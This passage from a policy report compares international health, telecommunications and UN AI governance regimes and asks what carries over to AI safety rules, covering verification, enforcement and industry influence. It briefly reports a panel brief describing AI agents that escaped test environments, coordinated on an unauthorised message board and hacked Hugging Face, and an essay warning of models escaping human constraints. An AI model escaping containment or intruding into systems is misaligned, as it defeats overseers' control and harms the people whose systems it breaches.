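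The Regulations call the second and third steps verification, but the state itself supplies the answer, so this is not an independent check. The WHO can compare the answer with other evidence, but it cannot send investigators without the state's permission, and there is no penalty for a late or false reply.

The WHO used this procedure at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. Its monitoring system also picked up a report of the cluster from ProMED, an online outbreak bulletin. The WHO asked China for information the next day. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline, and reported 44 cases. The WHO alerted other governments on 5 January.

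The later delays did more damage. Chinese government laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the first genome became public only on 11 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its advisory committee had split on the question. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. The panel also criticised the many governments that did little in February, after the declaration.

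Unofficial reports alerted the WHO within a day, and the problems began when it had to rely on China for the details. A stricter deadline might have brought a faster first reply, but it would not have given outsiders access to the laboratory results.

### A treaty without its central bargain

On 1 December 2021 a special session of the Assembly set up an Intergovernmental Negotiating Body, open to all members, to draft a pandemic treaty. It missed its May 2024 deadline and received another year.

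The hardest problem in negotiating the Pandemic Agreement was how to share pathogens and the benefits drawn from them. Vaccine makers need samples of a new pathogen, or at least its genetic sequence, and these may come from countries that cannot make vaccines themselves. Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, cite a 2021 letter in which the WHO's director-general and other leaders said that high-income countries had given 133 COVID-19 vaccine doses per 100 people, while low-income countries had given 4. Many poorer governments therefore wanted a guaranteed share of future vaccines in return for their samples. Richer governments with large research industries wanted fast access to samples and data with few conditions.

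The richer governments also wanted stronger duties to prevent and detect outbreaks. According to GHTC (2025), a coalition that promotes global health research, the United States and the EU sought ambitious surveillance obligations, and the Africa Group resisted them as expensive and unfair. Developed countries then asked for an annex on prevention but settled for a clause under which the Conference of the Parties will write non-binding guidance, as the developing-country magazine Third World Resurgence recounts. Trading prevention against sharing helped negotiators reach agreement, but each side also weakened what the other wanted most. The prevention duties now apply "subject to the availability of resources", and negotiators left the rules on sharing to an annex they had not yet written.

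The United States stopped taking part before the February 2025 session. In April the remaining delegations adjourned after negotiating for more than 24 hours without a break, then agreed on the whole text on 16 April. In the World Health Assembly's committee on 19 May, Slovakia unexpectedly called for a vote, and its prime minister said that the agreement violated national sovereignty. The committee approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* lists Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Russia, Iran and Egypt among the abstainers. Nearly 60 other members cast no vote, some because they were absent and others because they owed dues. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus on 20 May.

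### Two provisions from draft to final text

The first full draft of the Pandemic Agreement appeared in February 2023 and a revised draft in May. *Thematic Text Comparison* (Hosseinalipour and Morich, 2023) compares the two drafts, and The World and Japan Database (2025) reproduces the final text.

| Subject | February 2023 | May 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents during a pandemic | Support temporary waivers | One option keeps the waivers; the other has parties urge companies to grant licences | Cooperate on temporary measures already agreed elsewhere |
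| Royalties on publicly funded products | Require companies to waive or adjust them, as appropriate | The same, in one option | Encourage patent holders to forgo them or keep them reasonable |
| Breaches of the treaty | Governing body approves procedures, including remedies, at its first meeting | A standing committee reviews compliance | The parties approve a "non-punitive" mechanism at their second meeting |
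| Evidence for the review | Governments' reports, among other means | Governments' reports, submissions from any party, other relevant information | Governments' own reports |

#### Technology transfer

Technology transfer means giving another manufacturer what it needs to make a product. A patent licence is often not enough for a vaccine, because the manufacturer also needs production know-how that companies keep secret. Even the first draft referred to transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so the dispute was mainly about what governments could do if a company refused.

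In the last hours of the talks the EU, with Germany pressing hardest, tried to define technology transfer as voluntary. WTO rules already let a government license a patented medicine without the owner's consent, and developing countries refused because they feared the definition would make this right harder to use. The compromise was a footnote that defines "as mutually agreed" as "willingly undertaken", without prejudice to rights under other agreements.

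Developing countries also failed to win a power to compel access to trade secrets held abroad. Ellen 't Hoen, a lawyer who writes on access to medicines, concludes in Greenup and colleagues that the article is vague and adds few new obligations. But she values the regular meetings the treaty would create and a clause under which governments are to respect one another's use of WTO flexibilities.

Drug companies had obvious reasons to prefer the voluntary version. In May 2020 the WHO opened a pool for sharing COVID-19 technology, and manufacturers ignored it once they had vaccines. In 2023 the industry's international federation said that having no treaty would be better than having a bad one. Germany, home to BioNTech, which developed one of the first COVID-19 vaccines, took a position in the talks that matched the industry's. Companies did not necessarily write that position, since a government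 may defend patents to protect jobs and research. India and China also have large drug industries but sided with the developing countries on benefit-sharing, perhaps because their manufacturers expected to gain more from technology transfers.

The tobacco convention's parties could use Article 5.3 to try to keep cigarette companies out of policymaking because they did not need the companies' cooperation. The Pandemic Agreement has no equivalent provision because it depends on drug companies' factories. It needs those companies to agree to contracts with the WHO, which gives them influence that tobacco companies never had under the convention.

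#### The compliance committee

Experts had already found the first draft weak on compliance (Ravelo, 2023, *Pandemic treaty zero draft wins NGO approval, compliance will be key*). The May 2023 draft improved on it by proposing a committee, possibly of independent experts, that could examine one party's complaint about another and adopt recommendations by a three-quarters majority. The committee would have been "non-punitive", so even this draft lacked enforcement, but a government could not have kept an issue off the agenda simply by omitting it from its own report.

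The final mechanism lacks those features. It will consider governments' own reports and make non-binding recommendations. The parties could still let it use outside evidence, but they must adopt its rules by consensus, so a single party can block that. Disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree in writing.

It is harder to say who weakened this provision than who weakened technology transfer, because the negotiating body's officers compiled the drafts without marking which government had asked for each change. The United States was one defender of the general idea and had proposed a compliance committee for the Health Regulations in January 2022. Poorer states had reason to resist, since a committee might criticise them for failing to build surveillance systems that nobody had offered to fund. Governments facing domestic campaigns about sovereignty, as in Slovakia, also had reason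 to resist.

### The missing annex

Article 12 sets up the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system (PABS). In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer is to give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. It must donate at least 10 per cent of its production and offer the rest of the WHO's share for sale to the WHO at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would aim to provide 10 million, including at least 5 million as a donation.

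A company becomes obliged to meet the 20 per cent target by signing a contract with the WHO, and the agreement leaves the annex to define "participating manufacturer". Unless the annex makes participation hard to avoid, a company could escape the target by not signing.

The Assembly gave a new working group, open to all states, until May 2026 to write the annex. The group missed the deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two models that delegations then discussed. Both would trace samples with permanent identifiers and use a network of laboratories that the WHO coordinates.

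- Under the Africa Group's federated model, samples and raw data stay in the hands of the countries or regions that supply them. A manufacturer must accept the supplier's terms and sign a contract with the WHO before it gets access.
- Under the EU's hybrid model, existing laboratories and databases continue to operate under common rules, with different conditions for different kinds of access.

States disagree about when contractual obligations should begin as well as what they should contain. In December 2025 more than 80 states backed draft standard contracts that would tie access to benefits from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that imposing full obligations at the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and push users out of the system. The Assembly's May decision moved partway towards the first group's position by asking for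 "legally binding contracts", but left their content open.

Some critics think access to pathogens is the wrong thing to bargain with. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, points out that companies can often get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere. Proving which sequence led to which vaccine may also be impractical. He would apply the duty to share when governments authorise or buy the product, a step companies cannot avoid. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access", and that countries will share faster if they can see what they will get in return. Love's proposal looks easier to enforce, but it would depend on the governments that authorise and buy most vaccines, including those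 that have resisted strict duties on their companies.

The working group's ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished annex. Its Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Member states again committed to finishing in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The Assembly could hold a special session sooner, but Buder wrote in July that negotiators thought this unlikely.

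Under Article 31, the agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex. It will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force, which could take years. Faced with a similar problem, the tobacco negotiators left the detailed rules on smuggling to a later protocol and opened the convention for signature at once. It entered into force within two years.

Leaving the bargain on pathogens to an annex kept the pandemic talks going. Delegations still disagree eighteen months later, so they would hardly have settled the details in a single week in April 2025. Tying signature to the annex also protected developing countries, which could otherwise have taken on surveillance duties and waited indefinitely for the benefits. But the parts everyone accepted, such as prevention plans and a global supply network, have no legal force either. Burci, writing in Greenup and colleagues,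 warns that the treaty should not be "held hostage" indefinitely, and notes that the Assembly's resolution offers no way out if the talks fail. By May 2027 governments may be tempted to accept a vague annex just so the rest can take effect, and the treaty would then enter into force with its main promise largely undefined.

### The 2024 amendments

Governments negotiated the amendments to the Health Regulations alongside the treaty and adopted them on 1 June 2024. The changes include:

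- a new and higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely or likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems, causes serious disruption and needs a coordinated international response;
- a committee of all the parties, with an expert subcommittee, to promote the Regulations' implementation;
- a mechanism to help countries find money for outbreak control, which is not itself a fund;
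- a national authority in each country to coordinate the work.

The amendments did little to fix the problem that the Wuhan outbreak had exposed. The American proposals of January 2022 would have let the WHO act on unofficial reports without first consulting the government concerned. If that government did not accept the WHO's help within 48 hours, the WHO would have had to share its information with other states when the risk justified it. Neither change was adopted. The compliance committee that the United States had proposed became a body that can advise and assist but not punish.

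The WHO notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024. Governments had ten months to reject them, and the new rules took effect on 19 September 2025 for all but a small minority of the 196 parties. The four states that had rejected an earlier set of amendments, which shortened these periods, had a year longer before the rules would take effect. No parliament had to vote unless national law required it. If the amendments had needed the individual consent of 60 states, as the Pandemic Agreement does, they would probably not be in force yet.

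The revised regulations took effect quickly partly because of the opt-out rule and partly because their requirements were modest. Governments would have had more reason to reject them if they had been required to admit foreign investigators, and the opt-out rule cannot bind a government that is determined to refuse.

### The American exit

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and to stop negotiating on both the treaty and the amendments. The Pandemic Agreement was not yet finished, so his government had no treaty to reject. The amendments, however, would have bound the country automatically unless it rejected them by 19 July 2025. On 18 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the United States had formally rejected them. They argued that the amendments would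 let the WHO interfere in national health policy, although the Regulations give it no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Italy also rejected the amendments.

The United States' withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, after a year's notice. It is less clear whether the country has also left the International Health Regulations. States outside the WHO can be parties to them, as Liechtenstein and the Holy See are, so the version from before the revision may still apply to the United States.

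The absence of the United States may have made the treaty easier to finish. Some observers told Greenup and colleagues that it improved the mood of the 2025 talks. Matthew Kavanagh, a global health scholar, called it possibly the "best-case scenario" if other countries could come together, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. But several of the largest vaccine makers are American. They can still sign contracts with the WHO, though their own government will have no treaty duty to press them to sign or to let the doses leave the country in a pandemic.

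## What United Nations bodies have agreed on AI

Since 2021, United Nations (UN) bodies have adopted five main texts on AI, all by consensus. None legally requires states to make AI safer. The United States has rejected UN rules on AI as firmly as it rejected the WHO's pandemic rules, but American opposition only partly explains why no binding rules exist.

| Text | Legal status | Content closest to safety | Checks on states |
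|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (November 2021) | Recommendation | Human oversight; no social scoring or mass surveillance | Governments' own reports |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | Recommendation | Encourages testing before release and the reporting of incidents | None |
| General Assembly resolution 78/311 (July 2024) | Recommendation | Mostly about help for developing countries | None |
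| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | Political commitment | Promises a scientific panel and a global dialogue | General review in September 2027 |
| General Assembly resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | Recommendation to states, but effective inside the UN | Creates the panel and the Dialogue | None |

The General Assembly can only recommend measures to states, but it can set up its own bodies without a ratified treaty. Resolution 79/325 did this, so it had more practical effect than the other texts, although it requires nothing of governments.

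### Principles without duties

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence with the support of all 193 of its member states. Under it, governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and as a rule they should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. Some of the governments that agreed to this were already using AI to watch their citizens. They could accept the wording because, like the tobacco guidelines, it was not binding. UNESCO also helps governments assess how ready they are for AI, but only if they ask.

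The United States sponsored resolution 78/265 in 2024, with more than 120 other countries as co-sponsors. The resolution covers only civilian AI. It encourages governments to promote testing before release and to support channels through which users and outside researchers can report vulnerabilities and incidents. Governments have therefore endorsed testing and incident reporting, but they have not agreed on what to test for, what results would count as too dangerous, or who should receive the reports. China sponsored resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity in poorer countries, a few months after resolution 78/265.

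*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert body that advised the UN secretary-general, looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. The body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being. It thought governments might later need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious. Governments took up two of its more modest proposals, the panel and the Dialogue, in the Global Digital Compact.

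### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Resolution 79/325 limits the panel to civilian AI and instructs it to inform policy without prescribing it.

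The United States did not block the consensus on that resolution in August 2025. But when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and voted against the appointments. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay cast the other vote against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Many of America's allies voted in favour.

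In a preliminary report released about a week before the first Dialogue, the panel warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio told UN News (2026) that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". In September the panel published a brief on AI agents that described a July incident in which agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

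These reports give every government the same evidence, which matters most to states without an AI institute. But the panel can't require a company to hand over test results or admit an inspector. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the Dialogue's session on safety. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they complain that the scientists and the diplomats work on separate tracks, and they want a formal channel from the panel's findings into the negotiations.

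### The first Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the ITU helped to run, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* officially counts 163 national delegations. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other attendance counts range from 2,200 to 4,200, perhaps because several other technology meetings took place in Geneva that week.

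Delegates did not negotiate a text. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. A summary of this kind is the co-chairs' own account, and no government has to accept its wording. As UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports, it identified four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI promises a great deal for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access;
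- gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential;
- respect for human rights, and in particular the protection of children, must run through the whole life of an AI system;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place for countries to meet.

None of the four mentions testing models before release, reporting incidents or verifying anything. The general reference to risks and the point about children come closest. The co-chairs also recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

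Safety was one of the four subjects on the programme, so participants may have raised it despite the omission. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora argue that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, and should publish their safety protocols. They also want someone to monitor and report incidents after release. They wrote this in their own names two months later, and the co-chairs did not list the proposals among the points on which governments were converging.

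The consultations before the meeting explain the gap better than a direct American veto, since the United States stayed away. In more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A ministry in a country with few data centres has more immediate worries than losing control of a model that someone else is training. The submissions are a rough guide to opinion, since civil society groups sent more of them than anyone else, but the difference between governments and the other groups fits the four points closely.

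### Criticisms from participants

In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab welcome the wider participation and note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Their main criticism is that the UN has no authority to turn such talks into enforceable commitments. They also found that neither the Dialogue nor the panel's report did much to identify who was responsible for the harms under discussion, including the companies that build frontier models. Military use and domestic surveillance were largely missing. Aneja and Gupta want the next Dialogue to set aside questions that need no more debate and work towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits.

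Civil society groups had asked for specific prohibitions in the co-chairs' summary. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report* lists biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse among them. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* records that participants at a meeting straight after the Dialogue also pressed for duties on developers to keep their systems controllable. None of these demands appears among the four points.

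The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact that September. Agreed wording would carry more political weight than a summary, but it gives each government a chance to remove what it dislikes. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the same centre, attributes both the UN's legitimacy and its difficulty in getting past the lowest common denominator to its universal membership.

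### What governments want

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He repeated the point at the Security Council in September, warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States objects more to international institutions than to cooperation itself. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had described talks with allies about joint responses to some national security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026).

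China, by contrast, supports a central role for the UN, and in July 2025 it proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) interprets this as an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote address at China's conference on AI governance in July 2026, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended.

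Chinese official writing has also become more alarmed. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges facing global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is good evidence that the subject has become acceptable at a high level in Beijing, but it does not show that China would let foreigners inspect its laboratories, which a verified agreement would probably involve.

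The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. In its statement at Geneva, the EU called for human-centred AI grounded in international human rights law, as did Australia and Uruguay. A global rule modelled on the AI Act would add little burden for the EU, because its companies must already comply with the Act.

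**Developing countries.** EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that speaks at the UN together with China, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its Geneva statement. It found that the theme most likely to yield commitments was access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. It found very little in governments' statements about which forum should stop AI from becoming a danger to peace and security. Developing countries do not necessarily oppose binding safety rules, and small states such as Costa Rica have argued for them. Most, though, put access before safety, and some may fear that strict rules would keep the best models out of their reach.

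The Security Council is the one UN organ that can impose binding duties on all states without their individual consent. In 2004, its resolution 1540 obliged every government to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, including loss of human control. France convened the meeting on 23 September 2026, arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain and so falls within the Council's remit. The meeting was a briefing and imposed no duties. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have a veto, so the Council could impose a binding AI rule only if both accepted it.

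AI has become a bigger subject at the UN. National leaders mentioned it in 128 of 194 speeches to the General Assembly that month. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it.

### Smaller forums

If universal membership were the main obstacle, smaller groups should have produced stricter texts. Some have, but mostly not by much.

| Forum | Participants | Left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
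| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 46 member states, the EU and 11 others, including the United States and Japan | China, Russia, India and nearly all of Africa | Binding treaty, with testing "where appropriate" |
| Bletchley summit (2023) | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Most developing countries | Declaration recognising a risk of catastrophic harm |
| Seoul summit (2024) | 16 AI companies at first, for the company commitments | Governments did not take on these commitments | Voluntary safety thresholds |
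| US–China talks (2026) | Two governments | Everyone else | A channel for AI incidents |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*. Parties must manage the risks that AI poses to human rights and democracy, require testing before first use where appropriate, and consider whether to ban some uses. These duties go further than the General Assembly's encouragement to test.

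The convention is still fairly loose. It exempts national defence and lets each party choose whether to apply it to private companies directly or address them through other measures. The United States, which had pressed for looser treatment of the private sector, signed in September 2024 but has not ratified. Parties report on their own conduct to a Conference of the Parties, so there is no verification in the strict sense, and there are no penalties. Even without China or Russia, the group had to accommodate a reluctant United States, which hosts most of the leading companies.

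At first, the AI summits focused mainly on safety. At Bletchley Park in Britain, governments including the United States and China accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At Seoul, companies promised to publish thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This is probably the most specific safety rule that any of these forums has produced, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them.

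Later summits attracted more governments and focused less on safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement at the 2025 Paris summit. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration of voluntary and mostly general aims. The growing membership may have helped to weaken the texts, as Underdal's law would predict. But the hosts had also shifted the agenda to investment and development, and the United States had a new administration.

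The United States and China have reached the narrowest agreements. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

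Even so, the channel addresses something the Geneva summary left out. Only two governments had to agree, and they regulate most of the companies that could cause a serious incident. The other 190 or so governments have no right to the information shared through it, although an incident could easily affect them.

### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, a subject the Geneva Dialogue excludes. They do so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017.

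The group works by consensus. In 2019 it agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. In March 2022 delegates had to meet informally because Russia objected to the agenda. Governments later asked the group to formulate the elements of a possible instrument by the end of 2026, but did not ask it to negotiate a treaty.

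Supporters of a treaty have large majorities where voting is possible. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 to call on the expert group to finish its work with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against, although the United States had supported similar resolutions in earlier years. The Assembly cannot override the expert group's consensus rule, because the two are separate forums with their own rules.

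Industry influence is harder to see in talks on autonomous weapons than in talks on tobacco or food, because arms makers' customers are defence ministries, which help write their countries' negotiating positions. A military that expects these weapons to give it an advantage has its own reason to refuse a ban, whatever its suppliers want.

States have negotiated outside this forum before. In 1996 they agreed a protocol on landmines there that many governments thought too weak, and Canada then invited those that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one elsewhere. The Ottawa Convention was ready the following year and now has more than 160 parties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 five European states that border Russia gave notice of withdrawal. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could probably attract many signatures quickly, but it would probably begin without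 the states furthest ahead in building them.

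## What the cases share, where they differ and what carries over to AI safety

None of the bodies behind these rules can send inspectors into a country without its consent, and only two of the regimes include an international penalty for a breach.

| Regime | Industry influence | Verification | Enforcement | Later strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco convention | Heavy lobbying, but no formal role for companies | Governments' own reports; one trial review | None in the treaty; some national courts | Strict but voluntary guidelines; a protocol with 73 parties |
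| Codex food standards | Companies join delegations and supply data | National food inspectors | WTO cases, mainly against stricter rules | Revision by simple majority |
| Telecommunication regulations | Companies on both sides | None | None | Stalled, with two versions in force |
| ITU technical standards | Companies write many drafts | Laboratories test products | Buyers and market pressure | Few changes for about two years after approval |
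| Radio Regulations | Operators advise governments, often on opposing sides | Affected states measure interference | Loss of unused frequencies; no penalty for jamming | Binding changes every three to four years |
| Health regulations | Little documented | WHO can compare official and unofficial reports | None | Amendments bind states that do not object |
| Pandemic Agreement | Drug companies must agree to contracts | Governments' own reports | None | Not yet open for signature |
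| UN texts on AI | Little documented | None, or governments' own reports | None | A scientific panel and a recurring dialogue |

### Patterns and exceptions

Outsiders caught breaches most reliably when a breach hurt them directly and left something to measure. Satellite jamming does both, while an unenforced smoking ban barely affects other countries. Outbreaks fall in between, because other countries suffer but the best evidence stays in the laboratories of the country concerned. Releasing an untested AI model looks most like an outbreak, because people abroad can use the model but only the developer knows which tests it ran and the results.

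Effective penalties depended on something states or companies already wanted. Codex standards get their force from access to WTO members' markets, and the Radio Regulations get theirs from operators' need for protected frequencies. Even these penalties failed when a large economy could afford them, as with Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, or when a government thought its security was at stake, as with Russian jamming.

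Underdal's law explains the coverage of these texts better than their wording. Reluctant governments often failed to stop a rule and then stayed outside it, as the United States did with the tobacco convention and 55 delegations did in Dubai. The law best fits the UN's AI texts, because they impose no duties and every member could accept them. In the ITU's technical standards work, by contrast, one delegation can stop a sensitive draft, and this veto probably protected the public from the facial-recognition proposals.

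Rules tightened fastest where changes needed no new ratification. These changes were usually modest, but the milestones for satellite constellations were binding and strict. They placed a heavy burden on a few operators and freed frequencies for everyone else, which probably made them easier to adopt.

Companies had most influence where governments needed something from them. Food regulators needed companies' data and pandemic negotiators needed their factories, while health ministries could require tobacco warnings without the industry's help. Satellite operators also have great influence, but they often use it against one another, so governments can compare rival technical claims.

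### Evidence from other treaties

Eight regimes are too few to show which features make a rule effective. Steven Hoffman, who led the 2019 study of the tobacco convention's effect on smoking, also led a much broader review published in *PNAS* in 2022. His team screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports that only about 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine.

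The results ranged from child labour rates to trade volumes. To combine them, the team converted each one to a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty. It measures how sure researchers can be that an effect exists, not how large the effect is, so a tiny effect in a large dataset can score higher than a big effect in a small one. Trade economists often have large datasets, which may make trade treaties look more effective than they are.

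Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. A few may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and expected no consequences for breaking it.

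The team also compared four kinds of provision: sharing information, oversight, complaints procedures and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement went with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties without it "are unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". The evidence for this is thin. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the numbers behind it:

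| Subject of the treaty | Treaties in the analysis | With enforcement provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime, security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade, the finding rests on two environmental treaties, and anything else those two had in common could explain it.

Trade treaties succeeded with or without enforcement provisions. One likely reason is that a country loses export sales when it breaks a trade promise and its partners respond in kind. AI safety rules lack this deterrent, because a developer that skips its tests saves time and money, and no trading partner automatically penalizes its government.

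Treaties also had weaker effects when more states negotiated them, and those negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect. Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that treaties among fewer than five or so countries seemed to have more impact. But governments in small groups often agree already, which would produce the same pattern. Treaties negotiated through the WTO did well even though the WTO has more than 160 members, so a large membership does not by itself make a treaty fail.

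Studies found the largest treaty effects around the time of signing, much smaller ones after ratification and none from entry into force. Hoffman infers that negotiations change behaviour. Governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect of shallow treaties. If Hoffman is right, talks on AI could be useful even if they end in a weak text.

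The analysis has limited relevance to universal bodies. Its subject areas do not include health or telecommunications, and universal treaties, like the tobacco convention, lack non-members to compare with members.

Voluntary texts can also change very little. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* looked at four high-income countries four years after the WHO adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Most informants reported that the code had led to no significant policy change, as they had eleven months after its adoption. According to earlier work the study cites, such agreements need, among other things, campaign groups with enough resources to press for action and incentives that suit governments. The tobacco guidelines had such groups behind them, which may explain why many governments followed the guidelines.

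### Industry influence without losing the expertise

Participants in a study of harmful industries, *Complex Interventions for a Complex System?*, suggested a treaty for every unhealthy commodity, each with an equivalent of the tobacco convention's Article 5.3. Excluding industry completely would have much greater drawbacks in AI. To write a good testing rule, regulators need to know how developers train their models, which tests they already run and where those tests fail, and most people with this knowledge work for the developers.

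According to the research group Epoch AI, five large companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Three safeguards could limit the companies' influence without shutting them out.

A treaty body could appoint independent specialists to test models and advise governments. Codex's expert panels are independent, but companies supply much of the data the panels use. AI assessors would therefore need the right to run tests of their own choosing. They would also need rules on moving between regulators and companies, because the same small group of specialists is likely to work for both.

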